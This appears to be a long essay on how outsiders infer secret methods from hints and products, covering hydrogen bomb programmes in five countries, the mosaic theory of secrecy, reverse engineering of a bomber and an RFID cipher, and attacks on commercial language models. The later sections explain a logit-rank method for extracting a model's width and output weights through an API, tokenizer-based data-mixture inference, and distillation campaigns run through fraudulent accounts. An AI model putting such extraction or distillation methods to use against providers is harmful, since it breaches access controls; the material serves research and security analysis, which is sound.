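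Flyorov was right about the silence, since American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission. But silence in wartime could have had other causes, such as many physicists moving to radar. He could interpret it because he knew the field well enough to notice whose papers were missing, and because he had a result of his own that those people would normally have discussed. His letter may not have had much effect on Soviet policy, because spies in Britain had already sent Moscow reports on the bomb project.

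A deletion can be easier to interpret than information that was never published, because readers can see exactly what was removed. In August 1945 the US government released an official history of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The first version included a brief passage about an unexpected problem in running nuclear reactors. The edition that Princeton University Press published soon afterwards omitted it. By the usual account, Soviet readers compared the two versions and noticed the gap. The passage had been one detail among hundreds, but the deletion marked it as important. It is unclear how much this helped, because the Soviet Union also had spies inside the American project.

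### A guess about the internet's naming system

A software case from 2008 shows how quickly specialists can combine hints when they know there is something to find. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky had discovered a serious flaw in the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. Several software makers released fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he explained the flaw at a conference on 6 August, so that people would have about a month to install the fixes.

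The announcement was a feasibility hint, and named the affected system. The number of makers involved was a direction hint, because it suggested a weakness in the shared design rather than a mistake in one company's program. Anyone could also examine the fixes. Some researchers at first doubted that the flaw was new, but withdrew their objections after Kaminsky briefed them privately, which gave everyone else further reason to believe there was something to find.

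On 21 July, 13 days after the fixes and 16 days before the talk, the researcher Thomas Dullien published a guess at the flaw on his blog. He was not a specialist in the naming system, and argued that people with bad intentions could work out the flaw whether or not others speculated. His guess was essentially right, but readers could not be sure it was better than anyone else's until later that day, when a security company whose staff knew the details published a post confirming it. The company took the post down, but copies had already spread.

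### The mosaic argument

Governments sometimes use cases like these to justify withholding facts that look harmless. The "mosaic" argument is that an adversary can piece such facts together like tiles, so officials should judge each one by what it might add to the others. American agencies have used this argument to refuse requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act.

Officials can also apply the argument to a collection of facts that they don't withhold individually. NASA's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Compilation* (2013), lets officials classify a set of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that deserves protection and isn't revealed by the separate items. The removal of the source list from the Nth Country report follows similar reasoning. Every publication on the list was unclassified, but having the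 list would let a person skip much of the search.

Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, pointed out that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually use it to argue for doing something. Facts can combine into a secret, but that doesn't mean a particular fact would complete one, or that withholding it would prevent anyone from working the secret out. Morland had many sources and could probably have managed without most of them.

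In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, David Pozen (2005), then a law student, examined agencies' use of the argument, which became more aggressive after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He accepted that the theory was essentially valid but found that agencies had applied it in ways that were "unfalsifiable" and open to abuse. An agency can say that any fact might be the last piece an enemy needs. If a court asks what the piece would complete, the agency can reply that answering would reveal the secret.

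The argument also has no natural limit, because almost any fact could be useful in some combination. A chocolate maker that followed it would have to hide its suppliers, refrigeration bill and job advertisements, as well as the temperature on the wrapper. People would notice the gaps, and some of those would be hints too. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has criticised classifying compilations because it depends even more on personal judgement than ordinary classification does.

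Some rules set limits. NASA's rule requires the collection to reveal something new. Under nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, officials deciding whether to classify new information in an already declassified subject must make an exception for information that has spread widely in the open literature. Pozen wanted judges to examine mosaic claims more closely. A judge could ask an agency in private which other facts would complete the picture and whether an adversary could already get them. The judge would still have to decide how capable an adversary to imagine, which Bethe and Kidder disagreed about.

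## The hydrogen bomb in five countries

By 1979, when Bethe and Kidder argued about whether foreign scientists could work out the secret of the hydrogen bomb, scientists in four countries besides the United States already knew it. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the key idea for the United States in early 1951. Soviet physicists had it by January 1954, the British probably in 1955, the Chinese in 1965 and the French in 1967.

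The other four countries all had the same hint that a hydrogen bomb was feasible. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested one more than 450 times as powerful as the bomb it had dropped on Nagasaki, and the news soon got out. The four countries differed greatly in what else they knew.

| Country | First successful test | Known from outside | Contribution of spying | Years since first atomic test |
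|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1952 | Nothing | Nothing | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | 1955 | The power of US tests | Detailed reports on US work up to 1946 | 6.2 |
| Britain | 1957 | Fallout samples from US and Soviet tests | Possibly a US design that did not work | 5.1 |
| China | 1966 (full power in 1967) | Press reports, photographs of missiles, part of an older Soviet design | None confirmed | 2.2 (2.7 to full power) |
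| France | 1968 | The fuel, and the rough size, weight and power of US bombs; a British tip in 1967 | A few tips about US bombs | 8.5 |

The figures in the last column, where China is fastest and France slowest, depend heavily on when each country started trying. China set up a research group in December 1960, six years before its first success. In France, the defence ministry refused to pay for hydrogen bomb research, and President de Gaulle did not demand a bomb until January 1966, 31 months before the French test. Counted from these dates, France took less than half as long as China, although a few French physicists had been thinking about the problem for years.

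### The Soviet Union

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, left the Los Alamos laboratory in June 1946, almost five years before Teller and Ulam found the key idea. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history from 1952 in which Bethe argued that every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong, and that Fuchs could therefore only have led the Soviets astray.

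Fuchs's reports were probably more valuable than that. According to *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (Goncharov, 1997), a proposal that Fuchs made with John von Neumann in spring 1946 contained an ingredient of the key idea, but the Americans took another five years to see its value. Fuchs also described this work to the Soviets, who were no quicker to see its value. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) reports that the first record of the key idea in the Soviet archives is a memo of January 1954 by Yakov Zel'dovich and Andrei Sakharov.

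Bethe also believed that the Americans had found the key idea through a series of accidents, and that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviets did the same. The Soviets found the idea less than two years later. Bethe had pointed out that the discouraging American calculations of 1950 would have led nearly any scientist to give up. After the American test in November 1952, anyone who got the same discouraging results had a good reason to keep looking. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, thought the Soviets would probably have succeeded "very much later" if the Americans had not tested their bomb.

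Soviet scientists might have learned more from the fallout of the American test. Bethe thought competent scientists could have inferred the key idea from it, and would have needed about the three years that passed between the American and Soviet tests. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected samples a few days after the American test, but a chemist poured the concentrate down the drain before anyone had analysed it.

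Yuli Khariton, a leading Soviet bomb designer, said that Soviet fallout research was too poorly organised at the time to produce useful results. He also doubted that good samples would have helped much, because they might have shown which materials the Americans had used and something about conditions during the explosion, but not how the bomb was made. Khariton had an obvious interest in defending the originality of Soviet work, but his account fits the documents better than Bethe's, which Bethe admitted he couldn't prove. If Soviet scientists had got the idea from American fallout, they would have known that American bombs worked on the same principle, but Wellerstein and Geist found that they remained unsure of this even after developing their own.

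In his memoirs, Sakharov describes a different hint. The size of a later American test, evidently the one of 1 March 1954, convinced him that the American design was much better than the Soviet one, and he worked out what the Americans must have done. But the memo is two months older than that test. Sakharov may have confused two tests, or the 1954 test may have confirmed an idea that he and his colleagues already had.

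Some writers still suspect a second spy. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reported a claim by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman that someone at Los Alamos had passed on the secret. Historians called the claim sketchy but worth investigating. Wellerstein and Geist found no support for it in the Soviet documents. They added that the security services would probably have claimed credit by now if they could, because doing so would have discredited Sakharov, who became a dissident. They think the key idea more likely grew out of intensive work on an earlier, less powerful Soviet bomb tested in August 1953.

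### Britain

The British government decided to build a hydrogen bomb in June 1954. Its scientists had better access to fallout than the others did. British aircraft sampled the clouds from American tests that spring, in return for American participation in British tests in Australia (Norris 1992, *Questions on the British H-Bomb*). The Americans also shared debris from Soviet tests.

There are three accounts of where the British got the key idea. Norris suggested that the American samples may have provided early clues. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that British scientists told him in 1960 that they got it from the debris of the Soviet test of November 1955. The physicist John Ward said he worked it out himself in 1955, within six months of joining the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, where his job was to discover what Teller and Ulam had done. Norman Dombey and Eric Grove gave Ward most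 of the credit in the London Review of Books in 1992.

None of these accounts is well documented, since Norris was guessing and the other two rely on memories of events decades earlier. But if Ward's dates are right, he probably had the idea before the Soviet test. The debris would then have confirmed an idea Aldermaston already had, and Bethe's informants could have remembered the confirmation as the discovery.

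Ward recalled that the laboratory's director, William Penney, received the proposal coolly and said he might have considered it in wartime. Ward returned to the United States. William Cook, who ran the hydrogen bomb programme, was more sympathetic and had two other physicists continue the work.

Even with the key idea, Britain needed more than one attempt. The first test, on 15 May 1957, fell well short of the intended power, and after another in June Cook told a colleague, "We haven't got it quite right." A revised bomb succeeded on 8 November. Dombey and Grove put the first real success in April 1958, but later writers favour November. In 1958 the United States began giving Britain its own designs, so the British no longer had to work them out for themselves.

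### China

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, tested a reduced-power hydrogen bomb in December 1966, and exploded a full-power one on 17 June 1967, 32 months after the first atomic test. It moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than the other four countries, which Bethe called "a puzzle to which I have no solution".

Zhang (2024) pieced together *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* from Chinese memoirs, blogs and other publications. The Soviet Union had promised China a model of an atomic bomb but withdrew the offer in 1959. Chinese physicists nevertheless had an incomplete description of the bomb that the Soviets had tested in 1953. Nobody has established how they got it. After studying it for about a year, the head of the group concluded that it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb.

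The physicists also got special permission to borrow every issue of *The New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from a library in Beijing, and searched them for clues. They found only one sentence, which credited the hydrogen bomb to a "brilliant idea" of Teller's without explaining it. Even this may have helped, because it suggested that they were missing an idea and not just better materials or bigger computers. Magazine photographs of nuclear missiles also hinted at which direction to take, since the missiles were the wrong shape to hold a bomb like the Soviet one.

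The physicists could not tell from either hint what to try instead. In early 1965 they returned to the Soviet design and another early design, and failed with both. That autumn more than 50 researchers gathered in Shanghai to use a computer there. One calculation predicted an enormous explosion because a programmer had entered a wrong number, and the group learned from the mistake which quantity mattered most. On 29 October the physicist Yu Min explained a new approach to a colleague during an evening walk. Within a week they had calculations to support it, and in December the weapons programme made it the main plan, with the older design as a backup.

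This account is plausible, but it relies largely on people who took part and were proud of having succeeded without foreign help. Yu's work stayed secret until 1998, according to Caixin Global's *China's 'Father of the H-Bomb' Dies at 93* (2019), so outsiders had little chance to check the account while memories were fresh. Zhang's book on the Chinese programme, one of three reviewed in Zhao's *The Bomb is Back* (2026), came out only in November 2025.

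Some accounts also say that Qian Sanqiang, a senior figure in the Chinese programme, met Fuchs in East Germany in July 1959. Zhang thinks the meeting could have influenced one of the early Chinese designs. But that design resembled the American one that had failed, and the Chinese abandoned it as well, so any help from Fuchs may have delayed them.

### France

The French case is the best documented of the four, thanks to an article that Billaud and Journé published in 2008. Pierre Billaud directed the laboratory at Limeil, near Paris, where France designed its nuclear weapons. He lost the post in March 1966 under government pressure for quicker results.

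By 1965 the French knew which fuel hydrogen bombs used. Tips and magazines such as *Aviation Week* had also given them the rough size, weight and power of the American bombs in Europe. But Billaud recalled that this information was so cryptic that "we did not know what to do with it". He also regretted that they had no system for analysing the fallout from other countries' tests.

In January 1967 Billaud wrote a long report on the conditions a successful design would have to meet. The report did not fully explain how to meet them, but it started discussions at Limeil. One physicist noticed an odd effect in some calculations, and another explained it. In early April Michel Carayol, a physicist at the laboratory, saw how to use the effect and wrote a short note containing the key idea.

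For five months almost nothing happened. Carayol was reserved, and in his terse note he did not point out the importance of his proposal. Luc Dagens, who led the research, told Billaud "It must work!" but carried on with two designs of his own. Billaud found the proposal strange and did not encourage it, which he later regretted. Paul Bonnet, the deputy head of the weapons department, was in favour but did not push for it openly. The managers directly in charge were not nuclear physicists.

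The French could have chosen between Carayol's and Dagens's designs by comparing them with what they already knew about American bombs. Carayol's design was consistent with that information, while Dagens's designs were far too large and heavy. Nobody seems to have used the comparison to make the choice.

On 4 and 5 September about 20 scientists and engineers met to review the work. Carayol was on holiday, so a colleague presented the note, and there was no debate. At the end Jean Viard, the head of research, scheduled three designs, Dagens's two and Carayol's, for testing in summer 1968.

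### Cook's tip

Earlier that year William Cook, the former head of the British programme, had approached the French military attaché in London at embassy parties and told him that the French should look for something simpler. On 19 September the attaché brought more technical information from Cook to Paris. It was brief and contained no precise calculations, but Bonnet immediately said it showed that Carayol's design was correct. Two days later the department redirected its test programme to that design.

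Billaud believed that Cook acted with the British government's approval, as part of its effort to join the European Common Market over de Gaulle's opposition. Although the tip was private, it served as a confirming hint.

According to Billaud, the French would have had trouble understanding Cook's tip without Carayol's sketch, and might have suspected a trick. The tip and the sketch each made the other more credible, which Billaud called "a reciprocal validation".

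Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose the French gave Carayol a one in three chance of being right and Cook a one in two chance of being honest. An honest tip would match Carayol's design only if the design was right. Suppose also that a false tip would match a wrong design by chance one time in 20. The probability that Carayol was right, Cook was honest and the two matched is then 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. The probability of a misleading match is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/20, or 1/60. After a match, the chance that Carayol was right and Cook was honest would therefore be 10 in 11, or 91%.

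The French planned two bombs based on Carayol's design and a third in case the British had misled them. The first two succeeded, on 24 August and 8 September 1968, and the French never tested the third.

### How much time the tip saved

Billaud estimated that the tip saved one or two months. He argued that Carayol's design was already on the test schedule and that early calculations would soon have shown that Dagens's designs were inefficient.

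The French had planned to test all three designs in the same summer, whereas the chocolate chemists had to try one idea after another in their pilot factories. The tip therefore mainly saved the French from dividing their effort.

Billaud was well placed to judge this. He was responsible for one of the two successful bombs and knew how the department worked once it had decided on a test. He also admitted his own mistake about Carayol's idea, which makes him more believable. But he wasn't at the meeting on 19 September and relied on Viard's account of it. He was also writing about 40 years later, while disputing fellow physicist Robert Dautray's claim to be the father of the French bomb. A smaller British contribution would leave more credit for the French, including Billaud, whose January report had prepared the way for Carayol.

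Billaud's own account also gives reasons to think the estimate is low. The department had neglected Carayol's note for five months, so it might not have recognised the note's value as quickly as he assumed. He also thought that without the tip the French would have tested a smaller version first and gone on to full power only if it worked. That extra step could easily have delayed the full-power test beyond summer 1968, and the next French tests he mentions took place in May 1970. One or two months may be right for the laboratory work, but the bomb itself could have come a year or more later.

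Cook's advice in early 1967 to look for something simpler doesn't seem to have helped the French. When his second message came in September, they had Carayol's note, and Bonnet needed only one meeting to see what the message meant. This message was also more technical, so the note can't explain the whole difference in effect, but Billaud's remark about the sketch suggests that the note explains much of it. Morland had a similar experience when a veteran's remark helped him make sense of months of work.

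A confirming hint like this singles out an idea that people already have, and it can end a disagreement they have been unable or unwilling to settle. Managers who could not judge Carayol's physics could see that someone who had already built a hydrogen bomb agreed with him. The Chinese did without such help. Yu Min was deputy director of the theoretical division, and he presented his idea in person, with fresh calculations, to a group that was desperate for an answer. If Carayol had been as senior or as persuasive as Yu Min, the French might not have needed Cook.

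## Working the method back from the product

The French bomb designers had no foreign bomb to examine, so they needed William Cook to tell them which of their ideas was right. Outsiders with a finished product can check their ideas against it themselves. How much they learn depends largely on whether they can take it apart or only see how it responds. Someone limited to its responses learns less, but can keep testing new guesses.

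### A bomber taken apart

Near the end of the Second World War, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Union, which kept them. Engineers under Andrei Tupolev studied the design and copied it as the Tu-4, which first flew on 19 May 1947. At a Moscow air show that August, a passenger version flew with the bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). Observers could have mistaken the bombers for the three originals, but the passenger version forced them to accept that the Soviets could now build the type themselves.

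CBS News' *Piece By Piece* reported that the copying took about two years and that the Soviet Union went on to build about 850 of the aircraft. MiGFlug's *Tupolev Tu-4*, an article by a company that sells flights in fighter jets, says that the engineers analysed about 105,000 parts and produced about 40,000 drawings. The B-29 first flew in September 1942, four years and eight months before the Tu-4, but more than half of that time passed before the copying began.

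The Tu-4 was expensive even though Soviet engineers had the B-29 to copy. The United States had spent more on the B-29 than on any earlier aviation project, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Soviet Union did the same with the Tu-4. The engineers could measure a part, but factory staff still had to learn how to make it.

The Tu-4 differed from the B-29 in several ways. American sheet metal was sized in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet metal in millimetres, so Tupolev varied the thickness of the skin between 0.8 and 1.8 mm. The engines, cannon, radios and identification equipment were Soviet. Even so, the prototype was only 340 kg heavier than a B-29, a difference of less than 1%.

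Tupolev's engineers could see what Boeing had done but not always why. According to MiGFlug, Tupolev had them copy a repair patch, partly to convince the secret police that everyone had obeyed Stalin's order for an exact copy. The patch is evidence of copying, like the shared errors Babbage found in tables of logarithms.

### A cipher in a car key

Some products are hard to take apart but can be studied through their responses to inputs. In the early 2000s, millions of car keys and petrol payment tags contained a Texas Instruments chip that proved its identity by scrambling a number sent to it by radio. The company had not published the scrambling rule, or cipher. *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device* (Bono, Green and colleagues, 2005) describes how the researchers worked out the complete cipher. They started from a rough diagram that was already public and tested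 their ideas against real chips' responses.

A simplified example shows why they needed both. Suppose a chip takes a number from 0 to 255 and outputs 0 or 1. There are 2^256 possible rules for this, and each output rules out only half of those that remain. Someone without a diagram would have to test all 256 inputs, and a real cipher accepts far too many inputs for that. Suppose instead that a diagram shows that the chip has three components but not which of 16 types each one is. That leaves 4,096 possible designs, and studying the diagram for longer won't reduce them. Someone with both the diagram and the chip might need to test only 12 well-chosen inputs, because 2^12 is 4,096.

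The researchers could also use the chip to tell when they had finished, because a wrong design would soon predict an answer that differed from the chip's. Howard Morland could not test his ideas about the hydrogen bomb this way, which is partly why he published mistakes.

The work still took unusual skill. *Cryptanalytic attack on an RFID chip* (Bellovin, 2005) said it involved radio techniques, code-breaking and "Internet sleuthing". One of the six researchers argued in RFID Journal's *Attack on a Cryptographic RFID Device* (2005) that greater openness means greater security, but the team held back some details. Anyone who read the team's announcement knew that the attack was feasible and that there was a public diagram to look for.

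### The width of a language model

In 2024 two teams showed that the answers an AI model gives through an API can reveal an exact fact about its design.

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it first condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, h. The number d is the model's *width*. The model then multiplies h by a fixed table of weights, W, which has one row for every token in its vocabulary:

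scores = W × h

The result is a score for each token, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. A large model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but a width of only a few thousand. Each list of 100,000 scores is therefore a weighted sum of a few thousand fixed patterns, the columns of W.

In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five words, five prompts might give these scores:

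| Prompt | milk | dark | nut | mint | salt | How to get it from the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 8 | first + second |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 × first − second |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 × first − second |

The third, fourth and fifth lists add nothing new because each is a mixture of the first two, so the table of scores has a *rank* of 2. The rank never exceeds d, and it equals d if the prompts are varied enough and no column of W is a mixture of the others. An outsider can therefore find the width, d, by collecting outputs until new ones stop raising the rank. This takes more than d outputs, because five lists have a rank of at most 5 even if the width is 4,000.

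An outsider can recover W from the scores only up to changes that matching changes to every h would cancel out. For example, if someone doubled every number in the first column of W and halved the first number in every h, the scores would stay the same.

Real APIs did not show customers every token's score. But some reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, and customers could combine these two features to reconstruct the remaining scores.

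Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried the method on six open-weight models. They got the width right to within one in five cases. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because that model really uses only 757 of its dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then tested five of its closed models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
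|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found nearly the same method at about the same time, and they did publish an estimate for a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. From almost 6,000 outputs, they measured a width of between 4,600 and 4,650. They thought errors had inflated this figure and the true width was probably 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two. This argument is weak, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two. They then guessed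 that the model used about 7 billion weights for each token, as most known models with a width of 4,096 do, but both guesses have much less evidence behind them than the measurement.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent the method or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues also described how a provider could add false dimensions to make a model look wider than it is. Outsiders who measure a model's width today therefore can't be sure the figure is right unless the provider confirms it.

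The width probably would not have helped a competitor much. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to reach the layers before the last one. Finlayson and colleagues thought providers could reasonably choose not to block the method, because customers could use it to detect when a provider had quietly changed a model.

These results are dated, because they apply to models that OpenAI offered in early 2024. More recent work has found a different leak in the scores that APIs still show. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the 20 highest scores can be enough to predict, better than chance, details of the input that the user didn't ask about. This leak reveals what the model has encoded about its input, but nothing about the model's size or training. Anyone can read the width of an open-weight model from its published files.

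### Training data and the tokenizer

Developers rarely publish the text they trained a model on, but they often publish its *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, so that customers who pay by the token can estimate their bills.

Most developers build the tokenizer by *byte-pair encoding*. The procedure starts with single characters (strictly, bytes), finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats the search and merge tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, so it records which pairs were most common in the sample.

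Suppose a sample contains only English and computer code, with a share *a* of English. Three pairs occur at these rates per thousand characters:

| Pair | In English | In code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 5 |
| semicolon + new line | 0 | 20 |
| i + n | 12 | 2 |

If the tokenizer merged "th" before the semicolon pair, "th" must have been at least as common, so 30a + 5(1 − a) ≥ 20(1 − a), and *a* is at least 33%. If it merged the semicolon pair before "in", then 20(1 − a) ≥ 12a + 2(1 − a), and *a* is at most 60%. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further.

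In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on tokenizers they had trained themselves. Their estimates were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages, but by more than one point for mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages.

They then studied commercial tokenizers and estimated that GPT-2's sample was 99% English, GPT-3.5's was 63% code, Claude's was also mostly code, and GPT-4o's was 39% non-English text. The first 100,000 merges in the tokenizer of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, were a copy of GPT-3.5's, so they could analyse only the 27,744 that Meta had added.

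These estimates are probably less accurate than the tests suggest, because the researchers had to guess what sort of English or code each company had used. A developer can also train the tokenizer on one mixture and the model on another, so the percentages are good evidence about the tokenizer's sample but only a hint about the model's training data. They also can't show how the developer filtered the text or ordered it during training.

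### Size from speed, price and knowledge

Outsiders also estimate a model's size less directly, from how fast it produces tokens. To produce a token, a provider's chips must read every weight the model uses for it. Suppose the chips can together read 8 trillion bytes a second and each weight is one byte. If a customer receives 80 tokens a second, the model can use at most 100 billion weights per token. But the customer has to guess what chips the provider has, and providers can speed up a model by having a smaller one draft several tokens at once.

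Price gives a looser limit on a model's size. A provider is unlikely to sell for long below the cost of running the model, so a low price suggests a small model, but a high price could just mean a high profit margin.

Larger models also tend to remember more obscure facts. To estimate a closed model's size, an outsider can put the same obscure questions to it and to open-weight models of known size, plot the open-weight models' scores against their sizes, and find the size that would match the closed model's score. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attempt to do something similar with published benchmark results. Such estimates will be wrong if the closed model had better training data than the models it is compared with.

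Many models use only some of their weights for each token, a design known as *mixture of experts*. Their speed and price depend mainly on the weights in use, while their factual knowledge probably depends more on the total. So an estimate of 100 billion weights based on speed and an estimate of a trillion based on knowledge could both be right for the same model.

### How distillation works

A competitor may not care how large a model is if it can copy what the model does by distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that a developer with full access to the original model, the "teacher", can train the new one, the "student", on the teacher's probabilities or internal activity as well as its outputs. If the teacher gives "milk" a 60% chance of being the next word, "dark" 30% and "nut" 10%, a student trained on the probabilities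 can learn all three numbers, while one trained only on the teacher's text gets one word at a time.

Distillation through an API usually uses only the text that the teacher model produces. It can copy the teacher's behaviour without revealing how the teacher acquired it. Suppose a developer used reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve equations, with millions of scored attempts. A rival can train its own model on the solutions without learning which problems the teacher was trained on, how the developer scored its attempts or which training methods failed.

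Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argued in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. He also pointed out that in large-scale reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, which a teacher model can't supply. A teacher can still write the tasks or grade the attempts, so a developer can use distillation to get some of what a training method needs without knowing the original method.

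### The dispute over Chinese models

In 2025, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had distilled its models to build R1. OpenAI made broader and more detailed accusations in February 2026, when it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and said the companies had gone through resellers.

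Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Some of the details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is fairly strong evidence of who sent the requests and why, but Anthropic described the records without publishing them, so outsiders can't check them.

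In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). By September, it had accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to the news aggregator ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

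On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024 (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). Caixin Global (2026) reported that the agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

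China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the claims were groundless and that distillation was a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the United States (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The second point does not contradict Anthropic's complaint, because Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate, and says that it distils its own models. It objects to rivals distilling its models without permission and through false accounts. The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard, and Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

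The evidence is much weaker on how far distillation explains the Chinese models' abilities. Lambert thought that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he thought could meaningfully improve a model. One of Olmo 3's training sets, by comparison, had 20 billion. He still doubted that distillation was a crucial factor, partly because the companies' published research showed that they were good at reinforcement learning. He made this estimate before the far larger counts of September, so he may have underestimated the scale. Even an exact count of exchanges would not show how much a student model learned from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* noted that the disclosures don't measure this.

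When US officials claimed in July that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distillation, researchers objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to its technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). In August, The Stack described a paper by eight researchers suggesting that Moonshot might have obtained hidden reasoning from American models. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. The July objection is now weaker, but a company can distil a rival's model and still have good ideas of its own.

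Anthropic argues that people wrongly credit innovation for progress that depends largely on distillation. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, suggested that such progress may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). If he is right, companies that lose access to American models should fall further behind, and outsiders could observe this.

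Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, reportedly barred its researchers in 2023 from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If ByteDance kept to the ban, comparing its models with those of the accused companies could also give a rough idea of how much distillation helps, although the companies also differ in money, chips and staff.

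## What a correct description leaves out: skill, equipment and money

Bostrom argued that an idea may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. Whether the idea is the hard part of a method depends on how hard that preparation is. Some outsiders had a detailed, correct description of a method and still needed years to make it work.

### The TEA laser

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called Origin, got the first one working in early 1968 and kept it secret for two years. Other laboratories trying to run gas lasers at higher pressures had not got beyond about half an atmosphere, but Origin's ran at full atmospheric pressure. Its builders had gone ahead by trial and error, although people had assured them it could not work.

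Most British scientists first heard of the TEA laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. It looked easy to copy. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and any laser laboratory would already have had much of it. Someone who had built the simplest version before could make another in a few days. In summer 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from.

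- Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried.
- The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or one of their staff had worked there.
- Every laboratory that taught another had built a working laser itself. On two occasions people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed.
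- Contact was no guarantee of success. Many laboratories failed after a first visit and had to go back or telephone. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not find out why it didn't work, and gave up.

Secrecy was part of the problem. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always shows that you have done something, but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and the visitors didn't know what to ask.

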